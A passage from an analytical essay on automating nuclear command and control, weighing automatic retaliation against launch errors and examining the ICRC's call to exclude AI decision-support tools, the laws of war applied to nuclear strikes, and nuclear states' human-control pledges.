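Whether automatic retaliation is worth the risk depends on how much it deters and how often it errs. If a deliberate nuclear attack and a launch by error would do equal harm, the system reduces the expected harm only if:

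(yearly chance of deliberate attack without it) − (yearly chance with it) > yearly chance of launch by error that it adds

Suppose it cuts the chance of deliberate attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000:

1/1,000 − 1/2,000 = 1/2,000

The system would then have to add less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year. The United States held four threat assessment conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980. At that rate, an automatic system that was always on could mistake no more than about one in 5,300 of the alarms that led to such conferences for an attack. Lowther and McGiffin would switch it on only in a crisis, so there would be fewer days on which it could make an error. But Blair wrote that the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter, though "impossible to know", clearly rises in a crisis, when a false alarm is also easier to believe.

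Nobody can measure how much automatic retaliation reduces the chance of attack. No state has ever launched a deliberate nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed enemy, but that is weak evidence about chances this small. The probability of eighty years without an attack would be 92 per cent if the yearly chance of attack were 1 in 1,000, and 96 per cent if it were 1 in 2,000. Historians could not tell what a system had prevented either, since they would see only that no attack came.

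The error rate is equally hard to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it was below 1 in 2,000 a year, engineers would need about 6,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch. They could simulate thousands of crises instead, but the result would depend on how well the simulations matched real crises.

The two harms might also differ. A large launch by mistake would probably provoke a large reply, so treating the two harms as equal is a reasonable first step. But if an attack came anyway, automatic retaliation could kill millions of people without saving those the attack had already killed. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to answer a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they could have taken it for an accident. An automatic system would hold back in that case only if its designers had foreseen it and the software recognised it.

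The benefit of automatic retaliation also depends on how likely an attack already is. If other measures had reduced the yearly chance of attack to 1 in 10,000, automatic retaliation could lower it by at most that amount, and would have to add a smaller risk of error than that to reduce the overall risk.

### Retaliation with people in charge

Defenders of human control would rather ensure that weapons, people and communication links survive an attack than automate retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces, which would also reduce the temptation to automate. Submarines are the usual choice, because a leader who trusts them to survive does not need to act on a warning of attack.

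Relying on submarines to retaliate means accepting that a first strike may kill many people before the country responds, which Lowther and McGiffin objected to. The submarines must also be able to receive the order and remain hidden. Blair reported in 1993 that Russia was still building deep command posts in the Urals with hardened antennas for reaching submerged submarines. ChinaTalk's interviewees discuss future AI that could make the oceans "transparent", exposing submarines to detection, which would weaken the strongest argument against automatic retaliation.

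Delegation prepares for the loss of national leaders by letting other people decide whether to retaliate. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He presumed that some such arrangement still existed in 1993, and wanted the president to revoke it. He called it the American version of the doomsday machine, with fewer gadgets and more people able to launch. Each additional person could misread the situation or act without good reason. The host of ChinaTalk's interview asked how far down the authority should go, giving a 50-year-old in Nebraska and a 35-year-old in West Germany as examples.

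Redundant links and backup command posts reduce the need for delegation, because they make it more likely that a legitimate successor can give the order. They also cost money, give hackers more places to attack, and may use the same equipment, so that one flaw could disable them all at once.

If Podvig is right about Perimeter, it combined delegated authority with a very robust link, much as American commanders had delegated authority and aircraft that could launch missiles. In both systems, the person deciding would know that nuclear weapons had already exploded. He might still have to act before a second wave arrived, but he would not have to judge within minutes whether a warning was real. Replacing him with a machine would therefore save little time, but it would remove the possibility that he refuses to fire. Supporters of automatic retaliation think this possibility weakens deterrence,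 while opponents consider it a safeguard.

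## What the International Committee of the Red Cross says

The ICRC goes further than most defenders of human control, who want to stop machines from ordering a nuclear launch. It also objects to AI that only advises the person who gives the order. It stated this most clearly in an annex to its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, where it wrote that AI decision-support tools "must never be incorporated into nuclear-weapon command-and-control systems".

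In December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI. The annex to the ICRC's reply contains sixteen recommendations on decision-support tools. In the ninth, the ICRC asks armed forces to consider whether to use such a tool at all before they work out how to use it. It says they should check that the tool suits the task, has clear goals and can draw on good data. It adds that they may need to exclude some uses, and gives nuclear command and control as a clear example. The ICRC doesn't mention nuclear weapons anywhere else in the submission.

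### How the position developed

The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, a 2019 position paper updated in 2021, already mentions the use of nuclear weapons as a decision that AI might support. The ICRC asked states to preserve human control and judgement in all decisions with serious consequences for people's lives, but did not ask them to rule out AI support for decisions on nuclear use. It also suggested that AI tools might have to work at "human speed", because people can't exercise judgement if a machine proceeds before they have had time to think.

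In the paper, the ICRC warns that keeping a person in charge is not enough if that person doesn't know what the system is doing, has too little time to intervene, trusts it too much, or feels that the machine now bears the responsibility. It calls this last problem the "moral buffer". The warning applies well to a president with six minutes to decide.

The outright exclusion came later and appears on page 65 of the ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2024), a report for the conference of states and the Red Cross and Red Crescent. The wording is nearly identical to that of 2025. The source given in a footnote is the ICRC's *The international community must restore the vision of disarmament* (2023), a statement that Laurent Gisel, the head of its arms unit, delivered to the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 11 October 2023.

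The sentence closes a passage headed "AI is not suited to all tasks", and readers have to infer the reasons for it mostly from that passage. The ICRC argues that AI works better with clear goals and good data, and that war often provides neither. Fighting is volatile and enemies try to deceive each other, so data from one situation may not fit the next. The ICRC considers AI a poor tool for inferring an enemy's intentions and expects AI predictions of enemy behaviour to be unreliable. It is more comfortable with AI where the possible outcomes are limited and developers can test the tool properly, for example in a force's own logistics, in transport planning or in choosing between available weapons.

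The ICRC raises two problems with using several tools together. When one tool's output feeds the next, an error can spread through the whole planning process. Automation bias can also turn a commander into a "rubber stamp" who approves an attack without assessing it.

The ICRC gives no separate argument for the nuclear example. It seems to regard the case as obvious, and for some uses of AI it nearly is. A leader who receives a warning has to judge what the enemy intends, with almost no past attacks for comparison, and the enemy may be trying to deceive him. The ICRC expects AI to do badly in these conditions, but they don't hold for every task in nuclear command and control.

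### A recommendation rather than a treaty

The ICRC calls the sixteen recommendations "preliminary" and says the list is incomplete. They are not legally binding. States have given the ICRC a mandate to promote and help develop international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought, but only states can make a treaty.

The ICRC also does not present the exclusion as an existing rule. Its submission names some existing "redlines" for military AI, such as the bans on indiscriminate, biological and chemical weapons, which apply whether or not AI operates the weapon. AI in nuclear command and control is not among its examples. The ICRC does hold that any use of nuclear weapons could hardly comply with IHL, but that argument is about the weapons and would apply equally if no AI were involved.

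The ICRC is most concerned about the use of AI in autonomous weapons, military decision-making, and cyber and information operations. It includes nuclear command and control among many uses in military decision-making, alongside choosing targets and deciding whom to detain. The ICRC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the military domain*, a page of answers for the general public, lists the same three applications and does not mention nuclear weapons.

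The ICRC has campaigned far harder on autonomous weapons than on the automation of nuclear command and control. Once activated, these weapons select and strike targets without further human intervention. The ICRC has asked for new binding rules on them since 2021. Its president and the UN Secretary-General made the request together in *Call on States to launch negotiations on a new legally binding instrument* (UNODA, 2023), which the UN's disarmament office published six days before Gisel's statement. The ICRC (2026) repeated the request in March.

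| | Autonomous weapons | AI decision support in nuclear command and control |
|---|---|---|
| What the ICRC asks for | A binding treaty | Exclusion, with no legal form specified |
| Content | Ban two kinds and restrict the rest | Rule out every such tool |
| Detail | Proposals in 2024 for drafting the treaty | One sentence, given as an example |
| Deadline | Finish negotiations by 2026 | None |

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. Others could stay in use within limits on their targets, area, duration and number of attacks, provided that no civilians are present and, as far as feasible, a person can supervise them and switch them off. A system that only shoots down missiles over an empty sea might meet these conditions. The ICRC offers no comparable conditions for AI to advise on the use of nuclear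 weapons.

The nuclear position is stricter in content than the one on autonomous weapons, but much weaker in form. The ICRC doesn't explain why. It says that the form of any new measure may depend on how AI is used, and that states should give priority to the applications that put people at greatest risk. By that standard, AI in nuclear command and control seems to deserve more than a sentence in an annex. One possible reason for the weaker form is that autonomous weapons are already in use, while public evidence of AI in nuclear command and control is scarce. Another is that the ICRC wants states to abolish nuclear weapons, and might not want to negotiate a treaty on how to run them.

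### How far the exclusion reaches

The ICRC's definition of decision-support systems covers any tool that advises people using data such as satellite images, sensor readings or phone signals. The ICRC does not define "nuclear-weapon command-and-control system", a term that leaves out the communications part of NC3. The table applies the ICRC's wording to the kinds of software discussed so far. The answers are inferences, because the ICRC has not published such a list.

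| Software | Does the exclusion cover it? |
|---|---|
| AI that ranks strike options for a president | Yes |
| AI that judges whether an attack is under way | Very probably |
| A sensor that passes on raw data | No |
| AI that reroutes messages when a link fails | Probably not |
| AI that predicts which equipment will break down | Unclear |
| An alarm that follows simple fixed rules | Probably not |
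| An intelligence report written with AI outside the system | Probably not |
| A machine that launches without asking anyone | Not by this sentence, but other ICRC principles oppose it |

Early warning is the most important of the uncertain cases because supporters of AI expect the largest gains there. A program that identifies heat detected by a satellite as probably coming from a missile meets the ICRC's definition of a decision-support tool, since it gives an officer an analysis of sensor data. The satellite alone does not meet it. The Pentagon also treats warning as part of command and control, because situation monitoring is one of its five functions of NC3. A government that wanted to use AI in its radars could reply that command begins only when people start to discuss a response. That reading would defeat much of the purpose of the ICRC's position, since a president who launches on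 warning may depend entirely on the warning software's output.

Communications software usually doesn't advise anyone, so a program that finds a working route for a message is automation but not decision support. Software that warns a technician about a failing relay is harder to classify, because the ICRC counts recommendations on equipment maintenance as decision support. Taken literally, the exclusion could therefore stop a state from using AI to maintain its launch-order network. The ICRC probably didn't intend this, since it considers logistics one of the better uses of AI.

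In its 2019 paper, the ICRC described AI as the use of computers for tasks that require cognition, planning, reasoning or learning. It distinguished this from the "simple, rule-based control software" that existing air-defence systems generally use. By this distinction, an alarm that sounds when a signal passes a certain strength would not count as AI. But the ICRC also writes of AI tools "including" those based on machine learning, so other kinds must count too, and an elaborate planning program with hand-written rules might be one of them.

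The exclusion would not have prevented the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because none of them involved machine learning. Anyone worried about nuclear automation in general would need other rules for the older equipment.

The sentence also covers only tools that support a human decision, which leaves out a machine that fires by itself. It plainly rules out Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode, in which AI assesses the attack and reminds the president of his earlier choice, but it does not cover their automatic mode. The ICRC must also object to automatic launch, because the first of its sixteen recommendations requires human control and judgement in decisions that put people's lives at risk, and it said in 2019 that it would treat an AI system that directly starts an attack as an autonomous weapon.

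Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death, fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon less neatly. Under that definition, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, such as the shape of a tank. Perimeter's sensors look for nuclear explosions at home, and its missiles fly to targets that planners chose in advance. If Podvig is right, a person also has to decide whether to launch. A treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore not cover an automatic version of Perimeter unless its drafters considered such a system.

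Much also depends on what "incorporated" means, because tools such as Rhombus Power's can operate outside the nuclear network and still influence what officers tell the president. He would then be relying on an AI assessment that isn't labelled as one. The ICRC's other recommendations offer some protection because they ask users to check such outputs against all other reasonably available information, but an adviser can do this only if he knows the outputs came from a machine.

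The ICRC's recommendation covers uses "in armed conflict", but nuclear warning systems also run in peacetime, and a false alarm could come before any war has begun. States also build their command systems long before they might need them. "Never" therefore makes sense only if the exclusion also applies in peacetime, which is presumably what the ICRC means.

### The ICRC's nuclear policy

The ICRC has called for the abolition of nuclear weapons since 1945. Its delegate Fritz Bilfinger visited Hiroshima that August and reported in a telegram that the city was wiped out and that 80 per cent of its hospitals were destroyed or badly damaged. The ICRC concludes from this that nobody could give adequate help after a nuclear explosion in or near a city, because the explosion would destroy most of the local medical facilities and radiation would endanger anyone who came to assist.

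The wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which also includes the national societies and their federation (IFRC), shares this policy. In a resolution on weapons, the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2024) expressed deep alarm about a new nuclear arms race and about the use of nuclear weapons "with intent or by miscalculation or accident".

The ICRC and the IFRC both support the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which 122 states adopted in 2017. In *Humanity continues to live under the shadow of nuclear warfare* (2025), they counted 73 parties and 25 further signatories and urged all other states to join. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty does not directly keep AI out of any existing nuclear command system.

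Until nuclear weapons are abolished, the ICRC also wants states to make their use less likely. The nuclear chapter of its 2024 report mentions concerns that AI may enter command-and-control systems. But the immediate steps listed at the end of the chapter, such as taking weapons off high alert and promising not to use them first, do not include keeping AI out of those systems. The ICRC calls for this more than fifty pages later, in the chapter on new technology.

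The ICRC also kept nuclear weapons and AI separate in its later statements. *We must not only remember the past but learn from it* (2025), delivered to a preparatory meeting of the NPT's members three weeks after the submission on AI, called for urgent steps to prevent deliberate or unintentional nuclear use but did not mention AI. The ICRC's joint statement with the IFRC later that year did not mention AI either.

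For the NPT review conference of 2026, it prepared a working paper, the ICRC's *Reshaping risk reduction* (2026). This comes closest to the subject. The ICRC warned that human error and cyberattack threaten nuclear command-and-control networks, and that new technology increases the danger by making the networks more complex and vulnerable. AI would be an obvious example. Its list of established measures nevertheless contains no restriction on AI:

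- a commitment never to use nuclear weapons first
- removing weapons from high alert
- advance notice of exercises that may involve missile launches
- joint early warning centres, where states could clarify unexpected events as they happen
- a smaller role for nuclear weapons in security policy

The ICRC added three measures that states without nuclear weapons can also take: publicising what a nuclear explosion does to people, condemning nuclear threats, and pressing for an assessment of whether each nuclear power's doctrine complies with IHL. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2026) repeated them in its statement to the conference, again without mentioning AI.

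The working paper does not show that the ICRC has dropped its position. It is short and concentrates on measures that states have discussed at several earlier conferences and on ways to discourage nuclear use. But the subject was already familiar to states, because the General Assembly had addressed it in resolution 80/23. The ICRC has put its exclusion to those who discuss military AI but, in these NPT texts, has not pressed it on the states that own nuclear weapons. It will have another chance to connect the two subjects when the TPNW's members, which do not include the nuclear powers, meet in December 2026.

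Some of the older measures would address the same dangers as AI in early warning. Advance notice of exercises might have explained the four missiles the Soviet Union fired near the Kuril Islands in March 1980. A joint warning centre could have helped in 1995, when Norway's notice never reached the Russian radar crew.

### Would a total exclusion give up safety gains?

Chris McGuire, who wants AI used throughout nuclear command and control except in the launch decision, would see a drawback in this policy. If machine learning can reduce false alarms and save officers time, a state that refuses to use it gives up both benefits.

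The ICRC accepts much of this argument for other kinds of military decision. It writes that careful use of AI may allow quicker and fuller analysis of information, help commanders comply with the law and reduce harm to civilians. It wants armed forces to develop tools for that purpose, such as software that recognises groups of civilians and warns troops about them. One could ask why the same reasoning should not apply to nuclear weapons, where a mistake could kill far more people.

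By the ICRC's own criteria, identifying a rocket launch looks like one of the more suitable tasks for AI, because it has a clear goal, a small number of outcomes and real data from past launches. Judging whether a launch is the start of a war, and deciding what to do about it, looks like one of the least suitable. The criteria therefore support excluding AI from that judgement and decision, but not obviously from identifying launches.

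The ICRC does not address this objection where it states the exclusion. The rest of its annex supports a better defence than the one it gives. The annex sets out safeguards for the decision-support tools the ICRC would allow, and several of these safeguards are difficult or impossible to apply to a nuclear decision.

| Safeguard in the annex | Difficulty in a nuclear decision |
|---|---|
| Test the tool in conditions that resemble a real conflict | There has never been a large nuclear attack to model the test on |
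| Train every user, with realistic exercises | Presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, according to Lowther and McGiffin |
| Check its output against all other reasonably available information | A president may have less than ten minutes |
| Slow down on purpose to leave time for deliberation | Launch on warning imposes a deadline |
| Review each use, and suspend the tool if it proves faulty | Possible after a false alarm, too late after a launch |

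If a tool is acceptable only with these safeguards, and a state can't provide them, the state should keep the tool out of its nuclear command system. This argument is strong for software that assesses an attack or proposes a response during a crisis. It is weaker for a program that classifies individual launches, because officers can review its errors every day, and weaker still for one that finds faulty relays.

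Automation bias gives a second reason for caution, and it does apply to classifying launches. The danger from false alarms depends on two things:

yearly risk of a launch by mistake = (false alarms that reach the leader each year) × (chance that he acts on one)

Suppose a leader receives one false alarm every ten years and would act on one in 1,000 of them. The yearly risk that he acts on a false alarm is then 1 in 10,000. Now suppose an AI tool halves the number of false alarms, to one every twenty years. If the leader is as sceptical as before, the risk falls to 1 in 20,000. But if the tool's good record makes him twice as likely to act on its warnings, the risk returns to 1 in 10,000. If it makes him act on 1 in 300, the risk rises to 1 in 6,000.

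These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A supporter of AI can fairly reply that a leader should trust a better warning system more, because a larger share of its alarms would be real. The calculation also leaves out missed attacks, which AI might reduce. But fewer false alarms do not guarantee less risk, because automation bias can increase as a machine becomes more reliable.

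The ICRC also distrusts promised benefits because of how it usually judges weapons. Cordula Droege, its chief legal officer, told the UN Security Council in the ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight* that its delegates had seen first-hand what every new weapon did, rather than what its developers claimed or hoped it would do. For nuclear warning software, this approach puts the burden of proof on the governments that want to use it. That burden would be hard to meet, because the evidence is secret and the most important test would be a real crisis. But a strict burden of proof has a drawback, since existing warning systems never had to meet one and have produced serious false alarms.

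Some gains do not require AI, such as the simple error checks that NORAD added after June 1980 and the extra time a leader would have without launch on warning. This is probably the best answer for an organisation that wants to reduce the risk at once and has no interest in making nuclear forces more effective. Its political weakness is that governments have declined for years to take the measures on the ICRC's list. If they continue to decline, excluding AI would leave their leaders with the old deadlines and warning software.

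A defender of the exclusion might add, plausibly, that a complete ban is easier to keep than a partial one, because a state that lets AI classify launches could easily go on to let it estimate the probability of an attack and then suggest a response. But a ban is simple only if people agree on what it covers. Until the ICRC specifies whether warning belongs to command and control and which software counts as AI, two governments could both claim to follow its recommendation while one used machine learning in its radars and the other did not.

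## The laws of war and a nuclear decision shaped by a machine

The ICRC holds that the law requires people to make certain judgements before an attack, and that their tools must leave them able to do so. It does not claim that existing law bans AI from nuclear command and control. In *Law, Targeting and Nuclear Operations*, Boothby (2019), a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, goes through the rules for nuclear attacks one by one. He separates the law on whether a state may use force at all from IHL, which governs how it fights and binds both sides, whoever started the war.

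### The rules

Under the first body of law, a state may use force to defend itself against an armed attack or, in the view of most commentators, an imminent one. The force must be necessary to end the attack and no greater than needed to do so. Boothby stresses that retaliation and vengeance don't count as self-defence.

IHL adds the principle of distinction, which allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it, "in the circumstances ruling at the time, offers a definite military advantage". Whether a target is lawful can therefore change from week to week. The United States also counts objects that merely sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives, a definition Boothby considers too broad.

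Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, and the law gives no number for "excessive". *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) summarises ten documents on nuclear law that the command released. A 2018 briefing calls the judgement "highly open-ended" and partly moral. A memo from 2000 cites a much looser standard once proposed by the Joint Staff, under which civilian losses are excessive only when they amount to total disregard for civilians' safety. A programmer writing proportionality into software would first have to choose between such readings.

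Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Britain understands "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. It also holds that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

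The duty to review new weapons comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that 174 states had joined by 2018. The ICRC holds that states must also review AI decision-support tools that are part of a weapon system or of the process of using one. Reviewers must consider how people will use the tool, including their automation bias, and repeat the review when the software or its purpose changes.

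The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its own rules require legal advisers to review every operational plan and preplanned target. According to a Strategic Command memo from the late 1990s, summarised by Hayes, these rules make no exception for nuclear weapons. But a lawyer could approve every strike option without examining the software that will later recommend one of them.

### From a human duty to a limit on machines

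The legal argument for human control, which the ICRC set out in its 2019 position paper, has three steps:

1. The people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful in its particular circumstances.
2. They cannot transfer this responsibility to a machine.
3. The tools they use must therefore leave them able to make the judgement, which means they must be able to understand and question what a tool tells them.

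A sceptic could object to the first step that IHL doesn't mention AI, and that what matters is who gets hurt. On this view, it is hard to see what would be wrong with using a machine that hit only lawful targets and harmed fewer civilians than officers do. But proportionality compares civilian lives with military advantage, which have no common unit, so a program can make the comparison only with a rule or examples that people have given it. People would still have made the judgement, but before they knew the facts of the particular attack. This may be good enough for a narrow task, such as shooting down missiles over an empty sea. It is much harder to defend when the facts could vary as widely as they might in a nuclear war.

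The second step's claim that nobody can hold a program to account is correct, but keeping a person in the chain doesn't guarantee that anyone will be accountable. A president who launched because of a false machine warning could say that he relied on the best information available. The software's developers would not have decided to attack anyone. The crews could say that they obeyed an order they had no reason to doubt. Strategic Command's 2018 briefing tells personnel to refuse clearly illegal orders but otherwise to presume that orders are lawful, and says that subordinates need not ordinarily second-guess their superiors on proportionality.

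The state would probably still be responsible, because without an armed attack it had no right to use force in self-defence. It might plead an honest mistake, and even if it were held legally responsible, that would do little to help the victims.

A 1995 Strategic Command memo suggests a better place to look for individual responsibility. It argues that because the command writes the nuclear options, it must make sure they are lawful and can't use the president's order as an excuse. The same reasoning could apply to the officials who choose and approve warning software, who have months to examine it, while the president has minutes.

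An objection to the third step is that lawful attacks already rely on computed estimates. The ICRC accepts this. In some armed forces, computers estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, and commanders use the estimate as one source of information. Nuclear planners rely on models at least as much, since they calculate damage expectancy for each target, and nobody expects a president to check the blast wave equations.

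The law therefore can't require users to understand everything inside a tool. A more workable rule would require them to know what the output measures and when it tends to be wrong, and to have other information to compare it with. A casualty estimate can meet this standard because planners can spend weeks comparing it with population maps and rerunning it for different winds. An assessment that an attack is under way, displayed eight minutes before impact, usually can't meet it unless officers also have direct feeds from the sensors.

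### Are nuclear weapons lawful at all?

In December 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court replied in July 1996. The United Nations' case summary, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), lists the Court's findings and the votes.

| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No law specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
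| No law comprehensively and universally prohibits it | 11 to 3 |
| It is unlawful if it breaches the UN Charter's rules on force and self-defence | Unanimous |
| It must comply with IHL and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| It would generally break the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot say whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the state's survival at stake | 7 to 7, decided by the president's casting vote |
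| States must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

Three of the seven judges who voted against the tied finding, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, had also voted against the finding that no universal prohibition of nuclear weapons exists. The tie therefore doesn't mean that seven judges thought the weapons lawful. The opinion is advisory, so it does not bind states.

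The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion on the Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) called nuclear use "scarcely reconcilable" with IHL. But the Court did not have enough information to conclude that it would break the law in every circumstance. Britain had given the example of a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas, which might kill few civilians. The Court replied that no state defending such limited use had specified when it would be justified or shown that it would not escalate.

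Boothby notes that some commentators found the exception the Court left open for a state's survival inconsistent with the basic IHL principle that the same rules bind both sides regardless of their cause. Under this principle, a state whose survival is threatened has no right to kill more civilians, even though it has a stronger claim to use force.

The Court's unanimous finding that IHL applies to nuclear weapons is more useful on automation than its tied finding. The Court reasoned that IHL covers all kinds of weapons, including future ones, and quoted Russia, Britain and the United States as accepting that the law of armed conflict governs the use of nuclear weapons. A government would therefore struggle to argue that new software puts a nuclear launch outside the law.

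The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement considers it "extremely doubtful" that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons in compliance with international humanitarian law. In its 2026 working paper for the NPT conference, the ICRC added that any lawful uses would be exceptionally few compared with the many clearly unlawful ones. This leaves a slim possibility that Britain's example is right.

The United States holds that nuclear weapons are lawful but that their use must obey the law of war. The Pentagon's manual applies distinction and proportionality to them. Britain told the Court that it had always accepted that the general principles of the law of war apply to nuclear weapons. But when it ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that the Protocol's new rules do not cover them. France takes a similar view of the Protocol, and has also insisted on its full right of self-defence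 when joining agreements on nuclear-weapon-free zones. The United States considers itself bound only by the parts of the Protocol that reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states.

The dispute over the Protocol is therefore mainly about which of its rules were new in 1977. The Court held that all states must follow the rules that restated older customary law. Boothby thinks one could argue that the Protocol's proportionality rule was new, in which case the treaty would not bind Britain to it in nuclear operations. But Britain would then be claiming more freedom than the United States, whose manual says that a nuclear attack must not cause excessive civilian harm.

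Official positions may also be a poor guide to how states would act in a real crisis. *DOD Law of War Manual and Nukes* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015) recounts a meeting at which an American described the legal limits on a president considering nuclear use. A French colleague laughed and said, "We would throw the lawyers out the room!" This was only one remark, but a legal safeguard does depend on someone consulting the lawyers.

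### A naval base near a city

Suppose a country plans a nuclear strike on an enemy naval base five kilometres from a city. The base houses four submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A checklist in the Strategic Command papers covers whether the target is lawful, whether destroying it is necessary, which weapon is appropriate, and whether the civilian harm would be disproportionate.

The base is clearly a military objective if the submarines are there. Planners compare two warheads when choosing the weapon. All the numbers here are invented.

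| | Large warhead | Small warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying each submarine in port | 95% | 80% |
| Expected civilian deaths | 60,000 | 9,000 |
| Deaths per submarine destroyed, with four in port | about 16,000 | about 2,800 |
| Deaths per submarine destroyed, with one in port | about 63,000 | about 11,000 |

A computer can fill in this table, and the duty to minimise civilian harm favours the small warhead. But the table can't show whether 9,000 deaths are excessive. A planner might argue that each submarine could kill far more people than that. The ICRC might reply that the estimate leaves out people who die later for lack of medical care.

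The table also shows how an approved plan can go out of date. Navies tend to send submarines to sea in a crisis. Somebody therefore has to check on the day how many are still in port, because if lawyers approved the strike with four there and only one remains, the civilian harm for each submarine destroyed is four times as great.

The next table shows who would make each judgement if the country launched on warning, and who would if it relied on a fully automatic system after its leaders died.

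| What must be judged | Launch on warning | Automatic retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Is an attack under way? | The president, from sensor data and his staff's assessment | Software, from nuclear explosions and lost contact |
| Would hitting the base help to end it? | The president, probably relying on a plan written earlier | Whoever chose the response before the war |
| Are the submarines in port? | Officers, if they have a recent image and time to mention it | Software, if its satellites still work |
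| How many civilians would die? | Planners, from an estimate that may be out of date | Planners, from an estimate made before the war changed the city |
| Is that number excessive? | Lawyers and planners in advance, and the president again if he asks | Nobody after the system is switched on |
| Should the strike be called off? | The president, until the missiles leave | Nobody |

A government that launched on warning could say that it did everything feasible in six minutes. Critics could reply that it chose the deadline. If its forces could survive a first strike, it could have waited for better information, so more checks were feasible. No court has tested this argument on a nuclear launch, and a government that expected to lose most of its missiles would reject it.

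A nuclear strike launched on a false alarm would break the law in a different way from a strike on a badly chosen target. The targeted base would still be a military objective, and the estimate of civilian deaths would be the same. The main legal problem would be that the state had no right to use force at all, because nobody had attacked. The ICRC bases its argument about human judgement on international humanitarian law, but the worst mistake a warning program could make falls mostly under the law of self-defence, which gives a separate reason for a person to check the warning.

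Even if the attack is real, destroying the base would not stop warheads already in flight. Destroying it could count as self-defence if the submarines there were likely to fire next, but it would fail Boothby's test if the purpose were only to punish. Under automatic retaliation, software would have to tell these cases apart when the enemy might have fired by accident or already stopped.

A government might instead call the strike a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy obey the law again. Additional Protocol I bans reprisals against civilians, but Boothby counts this ban among the rules the Protocol introduced, so Britain's declaration would exempt its nuclear weapons from it. But the argument is hard to make for an automatic system, because someone has to judge whether the enemy has changed its behaviour and the reprisals should end.

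The duty to call off an unlawful attack is particularly hard to apply to automatic retaliation. Britain understands it to bind only people who have the authority and practical possibility to call off the attack. Once the system is running and the leaders are dead, there is no such person, so on a literal reading nobody would breach the duty. It seems more sensible to treat switching the system on as the decision to attack. Whoever switched it on would then have to judge in advance whether every strike it might order would be lawful. They could hardly do that for this base, since they wouldn't know how many submarines would be in port or why the war had begun. An officer in a reserve command post might know little more, but could refuse to fire for that reason.

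### Does the argument depend on nuclear weapons being unlawful?

If every use of nuclear weapons is unlawful, a launch is unlawful whether a human or a machine advised it. Bad machine advice would then add little to the legal objection. The main reason to keep AI out of the decision would be the practical one that it might make a launch more likely.

The United States and Britain believe that some uses of nuclear weapons are lawful. If they are right, somebody must distinguish those uses from unlawful ones. Legality depends on the target's location, the choice of weapon and the number of civilians nearby, so a strike on warships might be lawful far out at sea but unlawful in port. The American and British positions therefore make human judgement more important, and the legal case against automating that judgement does not depend on the ICRC's view of the weapons.

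But this legal argument supports less than the ICRC asks for. It is very strong against a machine that launches weapons by itself at targets near civilians. It is also strong against software that warns a president of an attack when nobody can check the warning in time. It doesn't rule out casualty models that planners examine in peacetime, or a program that classifies sensor data if officers can compare its results with the original data. The law alone doesn't justify "never", so the ICRC also has to rely on evidence about how machines fail and how people use them.

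The argument also applies to some systems without AI. A president with six minutes, a plan written years earlier and a warning from a conventional computer may be no better able to judge whether a strike is lawful than one who relies on AI. A government that took the legal duty seriously would have to reconsider launch on warning as well as its use of AI.

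## What nuclear-armed states have promised and how they defend it

The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have all said that people will control the use of their nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a review of these statements by the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, finds a broad but loose consensus. The ICRC wants AI advice kept out of nuclear command and control, but none of the promises would do that. The strongest require a person to be involved in preparing information for a leader, while the narrowest mention only the leader's decision.

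### Informing, deciding and executing

In January 2021, a US government commission on AI recommended that the main nuclear states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Eighteen months later, France, the United Kingdom and the United States went further and promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They made the promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for the NPT review conference.

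The promise covers early warning because it includes "informing", and a leader can hardly decide whether to retaliate without being told that an attack is under way. The word "executing" means that it also covers the crews who carry out the decision. But the three governments did not define "critical", "control" or "involvement". An officer who reads a program's estimate aloud to the president is involved in informing him, but has little control over what the president learns.

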